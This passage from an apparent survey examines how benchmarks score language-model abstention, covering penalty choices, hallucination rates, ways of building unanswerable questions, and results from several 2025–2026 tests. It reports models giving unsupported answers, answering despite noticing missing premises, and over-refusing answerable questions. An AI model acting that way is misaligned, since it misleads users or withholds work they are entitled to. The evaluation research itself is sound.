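Partly correct answers and abstentions both count as zero, whereas *CRAG* gives half a point for an answer with minor errors.

Applied to the invented test, with each score as a total out of 100, these rules give:

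| Score | Correct abstention | False refusal | Wrong or unsupported answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no credit for abstaining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 58 |
| Accuracy, credit for correct abstentions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 58 |
| *CRAG* and the AA-Omniscience index | 0 | 0 | −1 | 33 | 16 |
| Do Rosario and colleagues | 0 | 0 | −4 | −18 | −110 |

Only the rule in the second row distinguishes a correct abstention from a false refusal. Under the other rules, A would get the same score even if all 33 of its abstentions were false refusals.

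A benchmark can avoid choosing a penalty for wrong answers by publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about entities in a knowledge graph, reports all three. Responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both matched the entity's description 38.8% of the time. But Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of its responses and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on less than 3%. Readers can apply their own penalty to these figures, and Llama scores higher with any penalty above zero.

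### What a "hallucination rate" of 50% means

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are false. The formula is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The denominator is the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. On the 70 answerable questions, System A got eight wrong and abstained on 12, so its rate is 8/20, or 40%, although only eight of its 58 answers (13.8%) were wrong. System B got 12 wrong and never abstained, so its rate is 12/12, or 100%.

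A model that never abstains and gives no partly correct answers has a rate of 100% if it makes even one mistake. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would have a rate of 100%, while one with 10 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 60 abstentions would have a rate of 33%. The rate describes what a model does when it can't give the right answer, so a reader also needs the model's accuracy to find out how often it misleads people.

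The index is accuracy minus the share of all questions the model answered incorrectly, which is the hallucination rate multiplied by (1 − accuracy). In the original 2025 results, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it got about 49% of the questions wrong and its index was about −10. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth, since only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

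Scores have risen a lot since then. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads on the new set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. These figures imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%.

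Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, both 4%. The small model LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%. A model can get a low rate by abstaining often, even if it knows little. Fable 5.2 has a much higher rate but leads the index because it answers so many questions correctly that few remain for it to get wrong.

These figures measure whether a model abstains when it hasn't learned the answer in training. They don't measure grounded answering, because the models get no context and no tools, only an instruction that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A model that does well on this test could still give a price when the ontology lacks one, especially if it learned a plausible price in training.

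### Who should choose the penalty

The right penalty depends on what happens after a wrong answer, so the people responsible for the application should choose it, preferably with advice from those who would be harmed. A model's developer or a benchmark's designer usually can't know the consequences. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms in general-purpose tests, because the harms differ between problems, applications and users. They argue that even an arbitrary penalty makes grading objective if the question includes it.

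*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contrasts invented meanings for acronyms with false statements about how much an elevator can carry. In an ontology of office abbreviations, if a right answer saves a reader a minute and a wrong one wastes a minute, k is 1, and the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. System A would then be worth using and would score 33 points to B's 16.

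For an ontology of building equipment, an engineer might accept at most one wrong load limit in every 100 answers. The break-even confidence is then 99%, which corresponds to k = 99. Neither A nor B comes close to that standard, so a system that always refers people to the manufacturer would be better. Overstating a load limit is also more dangerous than understating it, so the scorer could set a higher penalty for overestimates.

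However, high stakes don't always justify more abstentions. Scoring an abstention as zero is appropriate only if it leaves the user no worse off, which may not be true when a nurse urgently needs a dose that the ontology contains. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −k and an abstention −m, the break-even confidence for answering is (k − m) / (1 + k). With k = 9, raising m from 0 to 4 lowers it from 90% to 50%.

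People who disagree about the penalty may still prefer the same system. A scores higher than B at both k = 1 and k = 9, so choosing between them doesn't require settling which of those values is right. A table of scores at several penalties shows where the ranking changes and whether any system scores higher than never answering.

The penalty also affects how large the test must be. If k is 1, a modest sample can show that more than half of a system's answers are right. If k is 99, it takes about 300 answers with no errors to show with 95% confidence that more than 99% are right.

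## Tests with missing answers, and how models do on them

Measuring abstention requires questions that the context can't answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) traces such tests to SQuAD 2.0 (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018). People wrote its unanswerable questions by hand to look answerable from the passage. Many newer tests start with an answerable question and make it unanswerable by removing information, which takes less work and pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable version.

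| Method | Example with the pizza fragment | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the supporting fact | Delete "Mozzarella is a cheese topping" and ask whether a Margherita is a cheesy pizza | Whether the model fills a gap from memory |
| Alter the context or question | Add a line saying that a Margherita has no tomato, and ask for its toppings | Whether the model notices a defect in material that looks complete |
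| Remove the right option | Ask for a Margherita's topping and offer only ham, olives and pineapple | Whether the model can reject every option |
| Write questions without seeing the ontology | Collect questions from diners | How the system handles the gaps that users run into |
| Ask outside the domain | Ask for the capital of Peru | Whether the model keeps to its subject |

Any of these methods can leave a clue that lets a model pick out the unanswerable questions without checking the context.

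### Removing the supporting fact

Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, build a test from a chatbot's own documents. A language model splits the documents into single facts and writes one question and answer from each. Filters then drop questions that resemble others in wording or meaning, and the remaining pairs become the knowledge base. To test a model on a question, a program removes that question and its answer from the knowledge base, then gives the model either all the remaining entries or the five most similar to the question.

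The researchers made 331 questions about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving in Singapore, and put them to GPT-4o. The needed entry was always missing, so any answer counted as a failure to abstain, even a true one. GPT-4o abstained at these rates:

| Prompt | No context | Whole knowledge base | Five similar entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite sources, and say if nothing is relevant | 1.8% | 26.6% | 40.2% |
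| Use only the context, and otherwise abstain | not tested | 49.2% | 60.7% |
| Treat the context as a narrator's opinion | not tested | 32.0% | 38.4% |

Even at the best setting, GPT-4o answered 130 of the 331 questions, and 87 of those answers were mostly wrong. *KG-Guard* (2026) reports comparable rates for gaps that were not created deliberately. When retrieval from a knowledge graph missed the right answer, the language model abstained 35% to 57% of the time, depending on the dataset.

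The stricter prompt raised abstention by about 20 points, but the main results don't include a run with the entries left in place, so they don't show how many answerable questions the prompt would make GPT-4o refuse.

The filters may also make a missing answer easier to notice. They keep only entries that differ from one another, so the five most similar entries may plainly be about something else. A gap in an ontology is probably harder to notice, because neighbouring classes have much in common.

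The labels may also be wrong, because several facts can together imply an answer that none of them gives alone. Foo and colleagues aim to ensure that no other single fact gives the answer, and wrongly infer that the rest of the knowledge base can't give it either. Suppose three entries state that a Margherita is a pizza with mozzarella, that mozzarella is a cheese, and that a Margherita is a pizza with cheese on it. The first two imply the third, so removing the third doesn't make its answer unavailable.

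#### Deleting an axiom

With an ontology, a reasoner can check for such leftovers. The procedure uses *justifications*. A justification for a conclusion is a set of axioms that entails it and contains no axiom that could be spared. A conclusion can have several. For each question:

1. Run the reasoner on the whole ontology, which must be consistent, and record the answer.
2. Find a justification for the answer and delete one of its axioms.
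3. Delete any comment, label or stored inference that still gives the answer or the deleted fact.
4. Run the reasoner on what remains.
5. If the answer no longer follows, keep the question in two versions, with the axiom and without it. If it still follows, another justification has survived. Delete one of its axioms as well and return to step 3, or drop the question.

Testing the opposite answer in step 4 is unnecessary for a yes/no question. Deleting axioms never creates an entailment, so a consistent ontology that implied "yes" can't start to imply "no".

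Take the question "Is a Margherita a cheesy pizza?" Its justification contains every statement in the fragment except the one about tomato:

| Deleted statement | Does "yes" still follow? | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Every Margherita is a pizza | No | Unanswerable |
| Every Margherita has a mozzarella topping | No | Unanswerable |
| Every Margherita has a tomato topping | Yes | Answerable control |
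| Mozzarella is a cheese topping | No | Unanswerable |
| A cheesy pizza is any pizza with a cheese topping | No | Unanswerable |

The control has four statements, like the unanswerable versions, so the length of the ontology gives nothing away.

Now suppose the ontology also has a domain axiom that anything with a topping is a pizza. The answer is still "yes" after deleting "Every Margherita is a pizza", because a Margherita has a mozzarella topping and so must be a pizza. Without step 4, the test would label this question unanswerable and penalise a model for reasoning correctly.

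Questions with several answers need more care. Deleting the tomato line only shortens the list of answers that the ontology supports for "What toppings does a Margherita have?", so the question is still answerable.

Deleting the closure axiom makes the olive question unanswerable only under the open-world assumption. The prompt should therefore tell the model to answer "unknown" unless the source is complete for the question, as some of Min and colleagues' prompts do.

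Deletion also can't remove a fact from the model's memory. Any current model has learned from its training data that mozzarella is a cheese, and many readers would accept a "yes" that relies on it. Rerunning the test with invented class names, much as Nguyen and colleagues replaced names in passages, would show how many "yes" answers depend on memory.

The answerable half of the test should include questions whose answer is "no", because models can wrongly abstain on them. In one example from *When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026), the ontology implies that a customer is not an active VIP, because the customer spent 500 and the threshold is 1,000. GPT-5.4 answered "unknown", which is a false refusal.

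A limited search found no 2026 test that carries out this whole procedure and scores abstention. The OA-RAG experiments include the reasoner check. After moving axioms into written definitions, Yang and colleagues verified that the remaining axioms alone no longer gave the answers, but that the axioms and definitions together still did. They dropped the 23 of 1,500 questions that failed this check. However, the answers were still in the text, so abstaining was never the correct response.

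In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) took conclusions from SNOMED CT, deleted one to four axioms from a justification for each, and asked o4-mini whether the remaining premises were sufficient. They don't describe running the reasoner again after the deletions, but this wasn't necessary. Every axiom in a justification is needed, and any other axioms the model saw were unrelated and belonged to no justification, so any deletion left the premises insufficient.

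The F1 score was about 0.93 regardless of how many axioms were missing. Half of the examples were complete, so always answering "sufficient" would score 0.67 if "sufficient" is the positive class. The result shows that a model can detect a missing axiom when the prompt tells it to look for one. It doesn't show whether the model would abstain when asked only the question.

### Altering the context or the question

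Changing one phrase can make a question unanswerable. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) gives the example of a puzzle about five girls in a row, in which Rekha is between Shalini and Neetu. The altered version says only that Rekha is sitting with them, so nobody can work out who is in the middle.

*RefusalBench* does this on a larger scale, with 176 kinds of alteration in six groups. The pizza examples here are invented:

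| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Two pizzas are called "the special", and the question asks what is on the special |
| Contradiction | One line gives a Margherita 263 calories and another gives it 410 |
| Missing information | The passage no longer lists the toppings |
| False premise | The question asks which ham is on a pizza that the passage calls meatless |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average price of all pizzas, and the passage gives two prices |
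| Not a matter of fact | The question asks which pizza is the most beautiful |

Each group has three grades of alteration. A low-grade alteration introduces a slight doubt that a competent reader can resolve, so the model should still answer. At the medium and high grades, it should refuse. Language models wrote the alterations, and edited text may read oddly, so a model could use the odd wording as a clue to refuse. The low grade guards against this because a model that refuses whatever looks edited will wrongly refuse the low-grade questions.

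Muhamed and colleagues started with 100 questions that the leading models they tested had answered correctly from an unaltered passage. Four language models wrote altered versions, and a version entered the test only if all four approved it. Requiring all four was sensible because, on average, the models approved 91% of their own alterations but 82% of one another's. This process produced 1,600 questions with a single passage each. The researchers built another 1,506 in the same way from questions with several documents. A human expert accepted 93% of a sample from the first set and 88% from the second.

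A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason, such as a contradiction. On single passages, Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, at 73.0%. With several documents, the best score was 47.4%, from DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1%.

Models score lower when they must give the right reason for refusing than when they only have to refuse. GPT-4o failed to refuse 4.3% of the single-passage questions that called for a refusal, but it picked the right category only 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to wrongly refuse more often, with a correlation of −0.78.

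Altering a question can also leave clues in its wording. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models that answer questions about a scene. Simple classifiers that saw only the text of the question were as good as specially trained models at picking out the ones that called for abstention, because words such as "who" and "design" were clues. Anyone building a test can run the same check and rewrite the questions if a classifier does better than chance without the context.

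### Removing the right option

The easiest way to write a multiple-choice question with a missing answer is to leave the right answer out of the options. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* describes ArcticAbstain, an October 2026 test built on 194 questions about findings in Arctic research. Language models wrote the questions from published papers and checked that each paper supports the right answer and contradicts the wrong ones.

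Every question has two versions. One offers the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The other replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Both have five options in random order, so models can't use the number of options to tell the versions apart. Eight models answered each version three times, for a total of 9,312 responses.

In the table, a false refusal is an abstention when the right option was available, and a false commitment is an answer when it wasn't. The last column gives the share of answers that were right when the right option was available. These shares are approximate because they combine the published accuracies and abstention rates.

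| Model | False refusals | False commitments | Rise in abstention, in points | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 89.7% | 3.9 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 91.4% | 2.6 | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 53.1% | 10.8 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 52.5% | 6.2 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 49.0% | 2.5 | 59% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 25.9% | 11.1 | 92% |
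| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 97.9% | 1.9 | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 98.5% | 1.5 | 52% |

Astra abstained often in both versions, so its lower rate of false commitments doesn't show that it is much better than Sol at noticing a missing answer. Removing the right option raised Astra's abstention rate by only 11.1 points, and the average rise across models was 5.05 points. Only the rises for Astra and Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after a correction for testing eight models.

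The rise is Youden's J for the decision to abstain. It corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 51% to 56%, where 50% is chance.

Astra's caution had a benefit, since it was right about 92% of the time when it answered with the right option available. But it handled the missing option poorly. Astra picked the right option for about 34 of every 100 questions. When that option was removed, its abstentions rose by only 11 per 100 questions, and its wrong answers rose by 23.

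These results are weak evidence about grounded answering, because the models never saw the papers. A model that hasn't learned a finding can't detect that the finding is missing from the list, and abstaining is reasonable when it can't answer, even if the right option is listed. The abstention option also covers both "I don't know" and "none of these is right". No expert in Arctic science checked the questions.

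Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, removed right options from questions on long passages that the models could read. They did so in two formats. In the pooled format, the model gets five questions about one passage and a single list of all their options, from which two right answers are missing, and may leave a question without an answer. In the separate format, each question has its own list, which includes "none of these". Six of the 11 models illustrate the results:

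| Model | False commitments, pooled | False commitments, separate | False refusals, pooled | False refusals, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 10.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 24.2% | 4.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 67.7% | 33.7% | 8.4% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 44.0% | 2.6% | 13.1% |

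Including "none of these" in the list reduced false commitments for every model and increased false refusals for 10 of the 11. Qwen3-32B went from almost never abstaining to abstaining on about half of the unanswerable questions, although the passages, questions and missing answers were the same.

Both experiments tested Gemini 3.8 Flash. With a passage and separate lists, it abstained on 89.7% of the questions without a right option and 18.0% of the others, a difference of 72 points. In ArcticAbstain, the difference was 3.9 points. The most likely reason for the gap between the two results is that the model could check the options against the passage. However, the questions also differed, and reasoning was off for the passages but set high for the Arctic questions.

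### Questions written without sight of the source

People who haven't seen an ontology will ask about things it lacks. Their questions are more realistic than edited ones, and if they come from actual users, the mix of questions is realistic too. But nobody knows beforehand which of them the ontology answers. The *Know Or Not* software can generate questions about a topic without using the knowledge base, but Foo and colleagues consider abstention scores on these questions meaningless because there are no reference answers. With an ontology, someone can translate each question into logic and use a reasoner to check whether the ontology answers it.

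Here, a question's vocabulary is a clue to whether it can be answered. A diner might ask about "dairy" or "delivery", and a system that abstains whenever a word is missing from the ontology would get many of the unanswerable questions right. But it would also refuse answerable questions that use a synonym. Including answerable questions in the diners' own words would expose this flaw.

The reading test IIRC has questions of this type, and LatWeave's near-total silence on it shows why a test also needs answerable ones.

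### Asking outside the domain

Asking a pizza chatbot for the capital of Peru tests whether it stays on topic, but the topic itself hints that the answer is missing. Chen, Hua and Xiao found that counting shared words is almost enough to spot an unrelated question. High scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence that a model will notice when the answer to a question within its domain is missing.

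A harder variant uses questions on the same subject as the source, but with answers that postdate it. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) used a wiki about the video game Minecraft, with a retrieval program that could search only pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The researchers took 700 answerable questions from those pages and 300 unanswerable ones from pages created later. Because the models could also answer from their training, the researchers checked whether any of them had already learned the later facts.

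The researchers dropped questions containing words such as "new" and "recently", which would have revealed the later facts. Each question also opens with a short scene based on the older pages, which leads the retrieval program to related text that doesn't contain the answer. All ten models tested without the scenes abstained more often than they did with them.

One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context doesn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor isn't a recognised item and would provide no points, which is the closed-world mistake of treating whatever the source omits as nonexistent. Thakur and colleagues call this kind of reply a *premise denial* and count it as a failure.

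The researchers tested 27 models, some both with and without step-by-step thinking, making 40 configurations. Retrieving five passages significantly raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 configurations, compared with no retrieval. Letting the model request up to two more searches significantly lowered that rate in 30 configurations, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In this test, the extra searches mostly made models more willing to answer without the needed fact, although searching again before refusing can recover a fact that the first search missed.

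### Reasoning and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (2025), which draws on many existing datasets, reports that training models to reason step by step made them more accurate but worse at abstaining. Larger models were not reliably better at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models and also attributes poor abstention to reasoning training. The reasoning models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

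Several studies suggest that these models often notice missing information and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes this pattern. Gu and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises roughly tripled Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's abstention rate, to 63.6%, but the model noticed the missing premise in 77.8% of cases. After training to decide whether a question is answerable before solving it, the model abstained in nearly all the cases where it noticed a missing premise.

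*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained a model on a single unanswerable question. The model learned to respond without instructions the way it already did when given a two-sentence instruction to abstain. It detected missing premises as well as before, but after detecting one, it answered anyway almost ten times less often. If one example is enough, the model probably could already recognise unanswerable questions and only had to learn to act on that.

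*Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for abstaining that doesn't require retraining the model. A program reconstructs the question from the model's reasoning alone and withholds the answer if the reconstruction differs too much from the real question. It made better decisions about abstaining than five other methods in 33 of 36 comparisons.

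Letting a model reason longer when it answers is different from training it to reason. In *RefusalBench*, allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning improved its refusals by less than one percentage point. In *DeclineCraft* without retrieval, switching thinking on significantly lowered correct abstention for eight of 13 models, and many of the lost abstentions became premise denials. This result changes if premise denials are scored as abstentions.

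Encouraging abstention can also make models withhold good answers. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), adding an unanswerable example to the prompt led 13 models to abstain on 272 answerable questions that they had previously answered. Their earlier answers to those questions averaged an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the questions they still answered, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models abstained more often but did not clearly get better at choosing when to abstain.

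### Comparing the tests

Most models in these tests gave unsupported answers to a large share of the unanswerable questions, and the exceptions usually refused many answerable ones. Changing the instructions or format shifted these rates by tens of percentage points. Newer and larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, although newer Gemini models did better than older ones on Eltahir and colleagues' passages.

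It would be a mistake to rank models by combining the published figures, because the tests reward different things:

| Test | Does the model get a source? | Are false refusals measured? | Correct response when the answer is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foo and colleagues | Yes | No | Any abstention |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Yes | Yes | A refusal with the right reason |
| *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* | No | Yes | The option "I abstain from answering" |
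| Eltahir and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No option, or "none of these" |
| Thakur and colleagues | Yes, and it may use memory | Yes | Admitting the gap without denying the premise |

GPT-4o seems too willing to answer in *Know Or Not*, where it answered at least 39% of the unanswerable questions at every setting, but too cautious in *RefusalBench*, where it answered 4.3%. The *RefusalBench* prompt gave it a set of refusal codes to choose from, which may have encouraged it to refuse. *Know Or Not* had no answerable questions, so it could not have shown that GPT-4o was too cautious.

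Some experiments remove facts but can't be used to study abstention. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) deletes important triples from knowledge graphs, much as an axiom test would, but scores responses by exact match with the original answer, so an abstention gets the same zero as an invented answer, and a correct guess from memory gets full marks. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) has a more useful design. It deletes one example from a solvable language puzzle to make an unanswerable version. Giving a model both versions shows whether it abstains because the information is missing or because it abstains often.
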